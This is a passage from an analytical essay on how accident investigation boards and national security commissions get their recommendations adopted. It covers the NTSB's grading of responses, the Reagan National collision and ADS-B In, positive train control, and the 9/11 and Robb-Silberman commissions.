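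The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island wanted a new regulator with strict standards, but did not think obeying regulations would be enough. It told the industry to also set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) within nine months of the accident, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. INPO sends teams to evaluate its members' plants and keeps their ratings confidential. Training also changed quickly. An INPO spokesman told *Time* that the industry had previously trained operators as if plants always ran correctly, and now confronted them with unexpected situations.

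The industry had started its own reviews, including one of operator training, soon after the accident, so these changes were not all due to the Kemeny commission. The commission probably made INPO more ambitious and harder to abandon. The companies also had an unusually strong reason to police each other, because a second accident at any plant could have ended public support for all of them.

The government kept the existing regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, despite Kemeny's criticism of its attitudes. The regulator's own report, *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission* (1989), reviewed what had become of Kemeny's recommendations. The regulator deserves credit for returning to the subject after ten years, though it was partly assessing its own work.

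### Deepwater Horizon: commissioners who kept grading

On 20 April 2010 an oil well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The accident killed eleven workers and spilled more than four million barrels of oil. A commission appointed by President Obama traced the blowout to management failures at BP and its contractors, and to the government's failure to keep regulation up to date with deepwater drilling. The commission published its report in January 2011 and then disbanded.

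Unusually, the members of the oil spill commission then formed a private group, Oil Spill Commission Action, to keep up the pressure. Its report card, *Assessing Progress* (2012), gave the Obama administration a B, the industry a C+ and Congress a D (Los Angeles Times, *Congress falls short on oil spill safety, panel says*, 2012). A year later the administration still had a B, while the industry had risen to B- and Congress to D+. Efstathiou's *Panel Report Card* reports that the members thought drilling had become safer, although Congress had still not tightened the law. Occupational Health & Safety's *Congress Gets Low Grade from OSCA* (2013) mentions a 15% increase in inspections in the Gulf.

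The former commissioners knew the recommendations better than anyone, but they were hardly neutral judges of whether people should follow them, and they had no official power to demand information. Still, the grades clearly showed which of the three had failed to act.

Because Congress passed no drilling safety law, the main reforms depended on regulations, which a later administration can rewrite. In 2016 the Interior Department issued a major rule on well control and blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well in an emergency. It relaxed parts of the rule in 2019, under President Trump, and tightened some of them again in 2023, under President Biden, though the commission's findings had not changed.

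### Fukushima: a parliament that investigated once

After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, the cabinet, the parliament, a private group and the plant's operator, TEPCO, each set up a separate investigation (*Lessons From Fukushima*, 2013). The parliamentary commission, known as NAIIC, worked for about six months. It was the first independent commission in the history of Japan's constitutional government, according to NAIIC (2012).

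The parliamentary panel on the Fukushima disaster concluded that the accident was "clearly 'man-made'", according to Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012). It recommended stronger monitoring of power companies, a review of nuclear law, requirements for a new regulator, and further independent investigations. In the English edition of the report, the chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, also traced the disaster to habits of Japanese culture, such as reflexive obedience. This may trace the causes back too far. A regulator can change its inspection rules, but nobody can carry out a recommendation to change a national culture, and blaming a cause shared by the whole nation lets particular managers off lightly.

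Japan replaced its nuclear regulator in September 2012. This was the biggest reform, but the commission's report can't have caused it, because parliament had passed the law in June, shortly before the report came out. Japan's Cabinet Office also lists later changes to emergency planning, including the appointment of a senior official in 2014 to coordinate it.

Ten years after the accident, a private group, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2022), returned to the subject and found that neither the government nor parliament seemed to plan its own re-examination. The group especially regretted this in parliament's case, because the original commission had been a new form of oversight.

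### Are organisational causes just good stories?

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once the outcome is known, that people should have seen it coming. Investigators who look for organisational causes are especially at risk of it, because they can search years of memos for warnings. The shuttle programme listed more than 5,000 critical items in 2003 and had granted about 3,200 waivers for them. If a different part had failed, investigators would probably have found an old waiver for that too.

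The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took this objection seriously. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, had compared flying with known faults to Russian roulette. The board replied that a person playing Russian roulette knows the next shot may be fatal, but NASA's managers did not see the risk that way. It tried to reconstruct each decision using the information available at the time. Safe flights separated the foam strikes, and each decision looked reasonable by itself.

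That answers the charge of unfairness to individuals, but it does not show that the board found the right causes. The board needed comparisons to show this, and it had some, including NASA's own decisions to stop for other faults and the practices of three organisations that had managed dangerous technology well. These are better evidence than a list of ignored warnings, but the board looked at only three organisations and chose them knowing that they had succeeded.

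Investigators may also find whatever their theory of accidents leads them to look for. The Swedish researcher Jonas Lundberg and two colleagues compared eight investigation manuals and summed up the problem as "what you look for is what you find". The Columbia board is an example. The sociologist Diane Vaughan had written a well-known book on Challenger, in which she called the gradual acceptance of warning signs the "normalization of deviance". She then largely wrote the board's chapter comparing the two accidents, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), and the chapter unsurprisingly found the same pattern.

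Vaughan may have been right both times, and the board had evidence that did not depend on her theory. An organisation chart showed that the safety office lacked authority, and government auditors had complained about its funding in 1990, long before the Columbia accident. Claims about culture are harder to check. The board could fire foam at a wing panel to see whether it would break, but it couldn't rerun NASA with a stronger safety office, the way researchers can rerun an AI model.

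The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a more basic doubt in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which drew heavily on Three Mile Island. He argued that some accidents follow from the structure of a system. If its parts can interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and trouble spreads faster than people can understand it, small failures will eventually combine into a disaster, however conscientious the staff. Extra safety devices may make things worse by adding complexity. Perrow thought that a commission promises too much when it recommends better management of such a system, and that the choice is between redesigning it and giving it up.

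Researchers who study high-reliability organisations disagree with Perrow, arguing that good design, training and management can compensate for human error even in dangerous work. The Columbia board used ideas from both schools and thought that neither fully explained the accident. Perrow's theory seems to fit Three Mile Island better than the shuttle accidents. NASA had known about both the O-rings and the foam for years, and needed to stop launches until engineers had fixed them, which did not require anyone to foresee a strange interaction.

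But the foam also partly supports Perrow, because no change of management could stop the tank from shedding it. NASA flew 22 more missions after Columbia without losing a crew, then retired the shuttle in 2011. Even at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been about two in three, so this record is weak evidence that the organisation had changed.

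## How accident boards get their recommendations adopted

The commissions on the shuttle accidents disbanded after they reported, but the NTSB is permanent and can repeat its recommendations. It often has to, because it cannot order anyone to carry them out. The Department of Transportation must by law reply to them, and the NTSB publicly grades the replies it gets and keeps asking, for decades if necessary.

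### Asking, grading and asking again

The board sends each recommendation to whoever is best placed to act, which may be a regulator, a company, a union or a state. Some recommendations are easy to meet. In September 2022 a seaplane crashed off Washington State, killing all ten people on board, after a part of its tail controls that was missing a small lock ring came apart. The manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, rewrote its maintenance manual to require a new ring whenever mechanics repair or dismantle the part. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the board closed its recommendation for this change and two related ones in April 2026, about three years after making them.

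When the board sends a recommendation to the secretary of transportation, whose department includes the FAA, the secretary must answer in writing within 90 days. The law, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*, lets the secretary adopt all or part of the recommendation, or refuse it. If the secretary agrees to adopt any of it, the response must include a proposed timetable. This section of the law doesn't cover companies, so a manufacturer can legally ignore the board's recommendation.

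In 2024 Congress stopped requiring the secretary of transportation to report to it each year on the status of the National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations. The same law requires the board to list, in its own annual report, the recommendations it closed because the department or the Coast Guard wouldn't comply, with each side's reasons. Refusals are now reported by the board, which has more interest than the department in publicising them.

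NTSB staff read each reply and draft a grade, which the board members then approve. The table simplifies the definitions in NTSB's *Status Explanation*.

| Grade | When the board gives it | How the board counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans a change that would comply | Not yet a success |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees, offers something inadequate, or is too slow | Not yet a failure |
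| Closed, acceptable | The recipient has made the change, or another that meets the same aim | Success |
| Closed, unacceptable | The recipient refuses and further argument seems pointless, or it never replied | Failure |
| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient convinced the board that the idea was wrong or unnecessary | Neither |
| Closed, superseded or no longer applicable | A newer recommendation or other events overtook it | Neither |

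An "acceptable" grade on an open case means only that the recommendation has been accepted, and implementation may not happen for a long time. For example, *Aviation Recommendations*, from the pipeline and hazardous materials regulator (PHMSA), lists a January 2008 recommendation on lithium batteries as open with an acceptable response.

If an accident has a cause that the board has already warned about, the board can reissue its old recommendation, which it calls reiteration. In June 2026, after a derailment in North Dakota, the NTSB again called for a faster phase-out of DOT-111 tank cars, an older design used for hazardous liquids. Reiteration takes little work and lets the board point out that the recipient had years to act.

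The board also campaigns for its recommendations. In March 2025 Homendy testified before committees of the House and the Senate on consecutive days, and that year the board testified to or otherwise supported state legislative committees 19 times. For many years it also publicised a "Most Wanted List" of safety improvements. Every issue on the list had to be based on at least one open recommendation, according to GAO's *National Transportation Safety Board* (2020).

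### Who adopts them

The board's 82% implementation rate covers more than half a century, so a breakdown of who complied in a single year is more useful. The table uses the NTSB's figures for 2025, which can count a recommendation more than once if it went to several recipients.

| Addressee | Closed, acceptable | Closed, unacceptable | Share acceptable | Open, unacceptable response, at year end |
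|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | 9 | 6 | 60% | 60 |
| Highway vehicle safety regulator (NHTSA) | 5 | 0 | 100% | 62 |
| Railroad regulator (FRA) | 5 | 0 | 100% | 38 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 90% | 11 |
| Rest of the Department of Transportation | 8 | 0 | 100% | 26 |
| Everyone else, including companies and states | 77 | 5 | 94% | Not given |
| Total | 113 | 12 | 90% | |

The highway vehicle regulator has a perfect score in the fourth column even though it has the most unacceptable responses in the fifth, because the board keeps a case open while it still hopes to change the recipient's mind. The FAA looks worse than the others partly because the board gave up on six FAA cases in one year.

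Aviation again had the lowest acceptable rate of any mode of transport. The board closed 17 aviation recommendations as acceptable and 8 as unacceptable, a rate of 68%. For all other modes together, it closed 96 as acceptable and 4 as unacceptable, a rate of 96%.

These numbers are somewhat uncertain, because the board's website gives different totals for 2025 (67 acceptable closures and 9 unacceptable ones) without explaining the difference. The website's totals give a rate of 88%, close to the annual report's 90%. 2025 was also a slow year, as the board averaged 188 acceptable closures a year from 2021 to 2025. The long-run rate has hardly changed. AIN's *NTSB* (2007) also reported 82%, although it described this as a share of all recommendations issued, which would be a harder test than a share of those closed.

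In at least two of its six refusals, the FAA cited something else it had done. After one accident, the board wanted the FAA to remind its inspectors how to spot the risks at an airline going through upheaval such as a merger or high staff turnover. The FAA replied that it had told its staff about the accident in a daily broadcast. The board pointed out that the broadcast came before the recommendation and did not mention those risks. In another case, the board wanted one set of national standards for commercial air tours. The FAA answered that it had extended its requirement for safety management systems to more operators, which the board did not consider a substitute.

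Recipients may be right to refuse some recommendations. The NTSB does not have to show that a recommendation is worth its cost, but the FAA usually has to show this before it issues a major rule. A regulator that accepted every recommendation would probably waste some of the industry's money. The board grades a careful refusal the same as a lazy one unless the recipient can persuade it to reconsider.

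### Follow-up in Britain

The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) cannot order anyone to adopt its recommendations either. Britain kept the European rules on air accident investigation when it left the EU, including the 90-day deadline for replying to recommendations. The deadline also applies to private companies. The AAIB publishes its recommendations, the responses and its assessments of those responses in its annual safety review.

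A reader in Britain can therefore see a manufacturer's refusal as easily as a regulator's. American law requires only the transport secretary to reply, though the NTSB publishes its grades for all recipients. Both bodies depend largely on what recipients tell them, since neither has the staff to inspect every workshop and cockpit afterwards.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport, just outside Washington, when it collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

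The board got its first changes quickly. By 7 March it had established that helicopters on one route flew too close to aircraft using one of the runways, and it made two urgent recommendations to the FAA. The secretary of transportation acted on them immediately. Restricting helicopters along a short stretch of river was easy, and after 67 deaths few people would defend the existing route.

The final report, in early 2026, contained 74 findings and 50 recommendations. The board blamed the FAA for letting helicopters fly near the airport without safeguards to separate them from airplanes (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The FAA had also failed to review its own data or act on earlier recommendations to move the helicopters.

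The most contested recommendation was to require ADS-B In, a receiver that shows pilots the aircraft around them and can sound an alert. Aircraft in busy airspace must already carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position, but ADS-B In is optional. The board has wanted the FAA to require it since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). When the board simulated the collision with the receiver on board, it found that the airline crew would have had a first alert 59 seconds before impact and another at 35 seconds. Homendy said the helicopter crew would have had 48 seconds' warning.

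The helicopter, however, was not broadcasting its position. ABC News' *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026) reports that the crew had left ADS-B Out off for security reasons, although this was only a training flight, and that investigators found the equipment would not have worked anyway. Ground stations can relay the radar positions of aircraft that don't transmit, so a receiver is still useful. But the board also wanted the military to stop flying unannounced through crowded civilian airspace, and this became the hardest part to negotiate.

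#### The argument with Congress

In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would have required ADS-B In. In the House it fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority required under a fast-track procedure. House committees had their own, broader bill, the ALERT Act, and the board graded it much as it grades a letter from the FAA. In February the NTSB (2026) told the committees that it could not support the bill as introduced, which addressed a few of the board's recommendations but did not fully implement many others, including the one on ADS-B In. The board also gave congressional staff a side-by-side comparison of the bill and the board's recommendations.

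The committees' leaders met the board over the next few weeks and rewrote the bill. In March, the NTSB accepted in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the new text would require actions that, "when completed, would address our recommendations". The House passed the bill in April by 396 votes to 10. The board seems to have influenced the rewrite, since the text changed within a month of its objection, although the victims' families were also lobbying hard.

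The two chambers did not agree on a single bill until the end of the year. The FAA could have started writing a rule in the meantime. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said in July that it could act on ADS-B without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. The same month, Homendy called further delay an "unacceptable risk to public safety" (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB*).

In September the board announced that it had graded 11 of the FAA's 33 responses as unacceptable. It gave the response on ADS-B In that grade because the FAA had not said whether it would write a rule. The FAA had, however, ordered the separation of planes and helicopters, finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities, and begun reviews in six more. It had not necessarily completed the other 22 recommendations, since a plan can be enough for an acceptable grade.

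On 7 December 2026 the leaders of four congressional committees announced a final agreement. Walsh (2026), in *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, sets out the main terms:

- All aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out, including military ones, would need a working ADS-B In by 31 December 2031.
- The military could no longer switch off its broadcasts for routine flights, proficiency flights or carrying federal officials. Special missions would remain exempt.
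- The FAA would review published helicopter routes nationwide and report to Congress on whether they are safe.

Under the agreement, outside auditors would also examine the FAA's oversight and compare the use of the military exemption before and after the change, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). As of 7 December, Congress had not voted on the final text. The negotiators expected to include it in a large year-end package, perhaps the government funding bill. If it passes and nobody extends the deadline, the requirement will take full effect 23 years after the board first asked for it.

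### Positive train control: fifty years

Railway safety offers a worse precedent. Positive train control automatically slows or stops a train that is about to hit another train, take a curve too fast, enter a work zone without permission, or pass through a switch set the wrong way. The NTSB first asked for automatic protection of this kind in 1970, after two commuter trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The railroads finished installing positive train control in December 2020.

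Fifty years somewhat overstates the delay. In 1970 nobody could buy the satellite positioning and digital radio that the modern system uses, so for the first two decades the board was partly asking for technology that did not exist. After that, the main obstacle was cost. When the Federal Railroad Administration wrote a rule in 2010, it estimated that the system would cost roughly 20 times as much as the accidents it prevented. A regulator that has to justify its rules by comparing costs with benefits would have had great difficulty requiring the system on its own authority.

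A train crash finally led Congress to require positive train control. On 12 September 2008, a commuter train whose engineer had been sending text messages ran a red signal in Chatsworth, a suburb of Los Angeles, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Both chambers of Congress had already passed versions of a rail safety bill. It became law five weeks after the accident and required railroads to install positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain toxic chemicals.

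Congress was not bound by the regulator's cost test. The board's decades of repeating its recommendation probably also helped, because legislators who wanted to act within weeks had a specific remedy available and a long list of crashes it might have prevented. That list had not been enough to get the remedy adopted before the Chatsworth crash. The board eventually counted more than 150 such accidents since 1969, with over 300 deaths.

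Even the statute did not get positive train control installed on time. As the 2015 deadline approached, most railroads were far from ready and warned that they would have to stop running many trains, so Congress gave them until the end of 2018, with the possibility of two more years. An Amtrak train had derailed on a curve in Philadelphia in May 2015, killing eight people, and another derailed in Washington State in December 2017, killing three. The NTSB found that positive train control would have prevented both accidents. Aircraft owners who don't want to buy ADS-B In by 2031 may well seek a similar extension.

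### What Congress added after the Colgan crash

Congress can also adopt a measure the board never recommended. On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop stalled and crashed into a house near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. The aircraft had slowed too much, and the captain responded to a warning of an imminent stall by pulling the nose up instead of lowering it.

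The board therefore made recommendations on stall recovery training, low-airspeed warnings, fatigue, and airlines' checks on the records of pilots they hire. The captain had failed several flight tests and had not told Colgan about all of them. The report also lowered the grades of at least six older recommendations, according to NTSB's *Previously Issued Recommendations Reclassified in This Report*. Two of these, from 2003, concerned low-airspeed alerts.

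In 2010 Congress wrote much of this into law, including stall training, a database of pilots' records and new rules to limit fatigue. The law's best-known provision required every airline pilot, including co-pilots, to hold the highest grade of licence, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Co-pilots had previously needed only about 250. But the board had not recommended a minimum number of hours, and both Colgan pilots had well over 1,500 when they crashed.

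The rule's supporters reasonably answer that Colgan hired both pilots before they reached that number. A higher threshold might have given the captain more practice, or kept a weak pilot out of an airline for longer. Critics reply that hundreds of hours in a small single-engine plane teach little about handling a stall in an airliner, which was the skill the captain lacked. The law partly reflects this view by letting the FAA accept fewer hours from pilots with certain academic training, and the FAA also accepts fewer from military pilots.

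The NTSB did not propose the 1,500-hour rule, although the rule followed an NTSB investigation and the victims' families campaigned for it alongside the board's proposals. The board therefore deserves neither credit for the rule nor blame for any drawbacks. The hours requirement took effect in 2013. The board had first asked in 2005 for airlines to check applicants' failed flight tests, but the FAA did not finish its rule for the pilot records database until 2021.

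## What national security commissions changed

The agencies that national security commissions want to change keep most of their records secret, so outsiders can't easily check whether an agency has carried out a recommendation. But two American political scientists have tried to count what such commissions achieve, and they got very different results.

### Two counts

Amy Zegart followed up the major unclassified studies of American intelligence and counterterrorism published between 1991 and the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Spying Blind* (2007) she counted twelve studies with 514 recommendations, 340 of them about intelligence.

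| Outcome | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 35 | 10% |
| Partly implemented | 30 | 9% |
| Implemented to an unknown extent | 7 | 2% |
| No action | 268 | 79% |

Several of the 35 successful recommendations had only asked for further study of a problem. Many recommendations that the studies agreed on failed. Ninety-four recommendations called for better coordination, because there were more than a dozen intelligence agencies and nobody was in charge of them all. The director of central intelligence nominally coordinated them but controlled less than a fifth of the intelligence budget.

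Zegart concedes that some of the proposals look unwise in retrospect. The four studies that published reports in 2000 or 2001 may also have left the agencies too little time to act, but they supplied only 42 of the 340 recommendations, and at least three-quarters of the others still led to nothing. However, only six of the twelve studies came from commissions. A House committee's staff wrote 74 of the recommendations, and the FBI's own strategic plan contained another 54. The count is therefore better evidence of how hard the agencies were to reform than of how little commissions achieve.

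Jordan Tama reached more encouraging conclusions. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), he examined all 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. He counted as a commission any temporary advisory panel that was set up by Congress or the executive branch, had at least one private citizen as a member, and had to report within four years.

Tama measured a commission's impact by checking whether the government had adopted its main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. He also interviewed 209 people, including commission members, staff and officials, and asked them to rate a commission's impact from one to five. *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews with a reply from Tama, gives some of the scores. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces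 scored lowest, at 1.33. The median was 2.95.

Commissions did better when they followed a disaster or scandal, when the executive branch created them, and when they had a narrow mandate. According to ThreatBeat's *Learning from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission*, commissions that the executive branch created after a crisis had an average of about half their recommendations adopted, compared with 31% for commissions that did not follow a crisis.

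Tama also thinks that agreement between Republicans and Democrats gives a commission much of its authority. He did not include this among the three factors he tested statistically, and it would be hard to test because most commissions reach such agreement. In *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011), he reports that more than two-thirds of them were unanimous.

The impact scores are the weakest part of the study. The median number of interviews behind a score was six, and some scores rest on only two. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers, complained that a 1996 commission on intelligence had scored lower than a 2000 commission on terrorism, although the government adopted none of the terrorism commission's main proposals in the following year and a half. Johnson had worked for the 1996 commission, so he was hardly neutral. Tama replied that officials would have taken quiet, internal changes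 into account. But some of the raters had served on commissions themselves, which gave them a reason to believe the work had mattered.

Zegart and Tama disagree less than their numbers suggest, partly because Zegart measured whether agencies had implemented a recommendation, while Tama measured only whether the government had adopted it. Most of the studies Zegart examined also appeared in quiet years. In January 2001, for example, the Hart-Rudman Commission warned of an attack on American soil and proposed a homeland security agency. The press and the new administration largely ignored it, so on 10 September 2001 the commission would have looked like a failure. After the attacks the next day, Senator Joseph Lieberman turned the proposal into a bill, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002.

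### Getting evidence from a reluctant White House

The 9/11 Commission doesn't fit Tama's pattern very well, because Congress created it and gave it a broad mandate. Congress acted largely because the victims' families held rallies and lobbied for an investigation. The White House opposed the idea, and President Bush signed the law only on 27 November 2002, after more than a year of argument, according to History News Network. Henry Kissinger and George Mitchell, the first choices to lead the commission, resigned within weeks. Thomas Kean, a Republican former governor, and Lee Hamilton, a Democratic former congressman, replaced them.

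The law gave each party five of the ten seats. In *Bipartisan Investigations* (2017), Kojm and Klein, who both worked for Kean and Hamilton, describe how the two leaders tried to prevent a split. They hired a single staff instead of one for each party, made decisions jointly and appeared in public together. They also had the commission agree on the facts before it discussed what to recommend.

The commission could subpoena documents and witnesses. It subpoenaed the FAA and the Pentagon for records of how they had responded to the hijackings. It negotiated with the White House rather than issuing a subpoena, because a court fight could easily have outlasted the commission.

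The hardest negotiation was over the President's Daily Brief, a highly classified summary that the CIA prepared for the president. The White House eventually let a small team read the relevant briefs and summarise them for the other commissioners. It also refused at first to let Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, testify in public, but later relented, and she testified under oath in April 2004. Two days later the White House declassified the brief of 6 August 2001, in which the CIA had warned that Osama bin Laden wanted to attack inside the United States. Bush and Vice President Cheney met the commissioners together, in private and not under oath.

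The former commissioners later credited the families with stepping in at critical points to get them the witnesses and documents they needed (Gorton, Kerrey and colleagues, 2014, *Today's Rising Terrorist Threat and the Danger to the United States*). No law gave the families this role, but the White House, which could have contested a subpoena for months, found it harder to refuse bereaved relatives in an election year.

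The election also threatened to break up the commission. Richard Clarke, a former counterterrorism official, testified that the Bush administration had neglected al-Qaeda, and Kojm and Klein recall that the members nearly split along party lines. The commission stayed together partly by declining to judge whether Clinton or Bush was more to blame. Critics complained that this excused one president or the other. The journalist Philip Shenon later reported that some of the staff thought the executive director, Philip Zelikow, had tried to minimise criticism of the Bush administration. The commissioners and former staff immediately disputed this, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

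### An old idea becomes law

The 9/11 Commission Report appeared in July 2004 with 41 recommendations. The main one was to create a director of national intelligence, who would manage all the intelligence agencies and their budgets without also running the CIA. The commission also wanted a national counterterrorism centre where the agencies would analyse threats together.

Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees at first opposed these changes. The families kept lobbying, both presidential candidates promised to carry out the recommendations, and in December Bush signed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. Besides the commission, Brookings' *9/11 and the reinvention of the U.S. intelligence community* mentions the election campaign and the failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq as causes.

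The idea of a national intelligence director dated back at least to a 1971 government report, and Hamilton had publicly supported it before the commission began work. Richard Falkenrath, a former homeland security adviser in the Bush White House, thought the recommendations were only loosely connected to the commission's analysis of the attacks. Tama argues that most commissions recycle ideas and contribute by making them respectable to both parties. That explains why the law passed, but it doesn't show that an intelligence director was the right remedy.

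Congress also gave the new director much less control over money and staff than the commission wanted, because the Pentagon worried that a powerful civilian director might neglect the needs of troops in the field.

### Commissioners without a commission

The commission closed on 21 August 2004, almost four months before the act became law. Its members carried on as the 9/11 Public Discourse Project, a private group funded by donors. Government Executive's *Bureaucracy hinders 9/11 commission recommendations* (2006) describes Kean and Hamilton running it with a tiny staff from a Washington office. Without the project, nobody with the commission's authority would have been left to argue for its proposals while Congress rewrote them.

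The project's last major act was a report card in December 2005. *Final Report on 9/11 Commission Recommendations* (Kean, Hamilton and colleagues, 2005) gave one A-, 12 Bs, 9 Cs, 12 Ds and 5 Fs, counting pluses and minuses with their letter, and marked two items incomplete. Some grades were conditional. Congress got an F for distributing homeland security money without regard to risk, but the grade would rise to an A if a provision in a House bill passed, so legislators knew which vote would improve it.

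Falkenrath (2005), in *9/11 Commission*, called the report card superficial. The commission could read secret files and compel sworn testimony, whereas the private group had no special access and did not explain how it had reached its grades. He asked how it could give the FBI a C for reforming its workforce without investigating the FBI again. His criticism is fair for grades that depended on what was happening inside an agency, but it matters less for the others, since anyone could see whether Congress had passed a law.

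In the 2006 elections the Democrats promised to carry out the remaining recommendations, and they won both houses of Congress. The new Congress then passed the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act of 2007. The table shows what happened to six of the recommendations.

| Recommendation | Grade in 2005 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Distribute homeland security money by risk | F | The 2007 act gave risk more weight |
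| Publish the total intelligence budget | F | The 2007 act required it |
| Create a board to protect privacy and civil liberties | D | The board was working by 2014 |
| Record foreign visitors' arrivals and departures biometrically | B | Still no system for departures in 2014 |
| Give homeland security committees sole jurisdiction | B | More committees shared oversight in 2014 than in 2004 |
| Create a director of national intelligence | B | In place since 2005, with limited powers |

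Congress could fairly easily fix the two problems graded F with a few clauses in a law. The reforms graded B had started well but needed years of further work, or needed powerful people to give something up.

In 2011 a group led by Kean and Hamilton listed nine of the 9/11 Commission's 41 recommendations as unfinished, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Tenth Anniversary Report Card*. These included reliable detection of explosives at airports and unity of command in emergencies. KETR's *9/11 Commission Leaders* (2011) also reports that unity of command was still missing.

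The clearest failure was congressional oversight. The commission found that 88 committees and subcommittees oversaw the Department of Homeland Security, and wanted one main committee and one spending subcommittee in each chamber instead. Gorton and colleagues found that the number had risen to 92 by 2014. Officials had to prepare testimony for all of them, and few of the committees could see the department as a whole.

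The commission had predicted this would be among its hardest recommendations to get adopted. Congress can reorganise an executive agency over the agency's objections, but only Congress can reorganise its own committees, so the change would need votes from the members who would lose influence.

### Did the new director improve intelligence?

Supporters of the reorganisation can point to failures it was meant to prevent. In January 2000 the National Security Agency had information that could have helped identify one of the future hijackers, but it did not share this with other agencies because none had asked. A director responsible for all the agencies can require them to share information and exchange staff. By 2014 more than 10,000 civilian intelligence employees had completed a posting outside their own agency, and about 1,000 more were doing so each year. One official with decades of experience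 told the former commissioners that sharing was far better than it had ever been.

Critics doubted that a reorganisation was the right response. Richard Posner, a federal judge, argued in a 2005 book on the reform that surprise attacks often succeed for reasons no reorganisation can fix, and that centralising intelligence could suppress useful disagreement between agencies. John Brennan, who had recently led the new counterterrorism centre, wrote the same year that he feared the changes were doing more harm than good. Zegart, who had documented the failure to reform before 2001, wrote ten years after the attacks that some of the reforms made since had produced more red tape than results.

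Other critics had almost the opposite complaint, that Congress had given the director too little power to make the agencies do anything and had added a layer of bureaucracy without the benefits of central control. Agencies still did not always share information. In 2011 the FBI's representative in Moscow received a Russian warning about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, one of the two brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon two years later, and did not tell the CIA.

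The supporters are probably right that sharing improved, although much of their evidence comes from senior officials describing their own system to the people who had proposed it. It is harder to show that the new post caused the improvement. The attacks gave every agency a strong motive to share, and presidents held regular meetings to make sure they did. The former commissioners reported that many officials considered personal chemistry between agency leaders at least as important as their legal powers, which suggests that the 2004 act mattered less than its drafters hoped.

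Nor does the absence of another attack on the scale of 2001 settle the question, since such attacks were rare before the reform too.

### A narrower commission on Iraq

In January 2004 David Kay, who had led the search for weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, told Congress that he had found none. Within days Bush appointed a commission under Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator, and Laurence Silberman, a federal appeals judge. He asked it to examine why the intelligence agencies had been wrong, but did not authorise it to examine how his administration had used their intelligence. Tama concludes that Bush mainly wanted to defuse the issue before the election.

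The commission reported unanimously in March 2005 and made 74 recommendations. In June the White House endorsed 70 of them. Frances Townsend, the president's homeland security adviser, then met repeatedly with agency heads to press them to act. Within a year the FBI had a national security branch and the Justice Department had a new national security division. The FBI's director had opposed the change to the bureau, and a senior FBI official later told Tama that it happened because the commission had persuaded Bush to insist on it. The official's account is unusually good evidence that a commission caused a reform, because it comes from the agency that resisted.

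Because the Robb-Silberman Commission's narrow mandate did not require its members to judge the president, they could agree more easily, and he could enforce their recommendations without admitting fault. Someone in the White House pushed for those recommendations, whereas the 9/11 Commission had to push for its own from outside.

But the mandate also left out the question many Americans cared about most, whether their leaders had exaggerated the threat to justify a war. The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated this but did not publish its findings until June 2008, more than five years after the invasion. The Robb-Silberman commission did well by Tama's measures, but those measures cover only what a commission recommends, not what it was forbidden to ask.

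### Publishing findings from secret evidence

A commission that relies on secret files still has to persuade people who can't read them. Members and staff of the 9/11 Commission had security clearances, and Congress exempted the commission from a law that would have required it to meet in public. It held 19 days of public hearings anyway. Each hearing began with a staff statement of what the commission had established so far, so a good deal of the evidence was public months before the final report.

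The commissioners wrote that report for publication from the start, and officials reviewed the chapters for secrets as the staff finished them. The published version has no blacked-out passages. Congress's earlier inquiry into the attacks published its report in 2003 without 28 pages on possible Saudi links to the hijackers. The government did not release most of that text until 2016, and the missing pages caused years of suspicion.

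The Robb-Silberman commission produced a classified report and a public one. The public version explained in detail how the agencies had misjudged Iraq, including their reliance on an informant who had made up his story, but it left out most of what the commission had learned about Iran and North Korea. Writing two versions lets a commission give officials specific advice on matters that are still sensitive, but outsiders can't check whether officials follow the classified advice.

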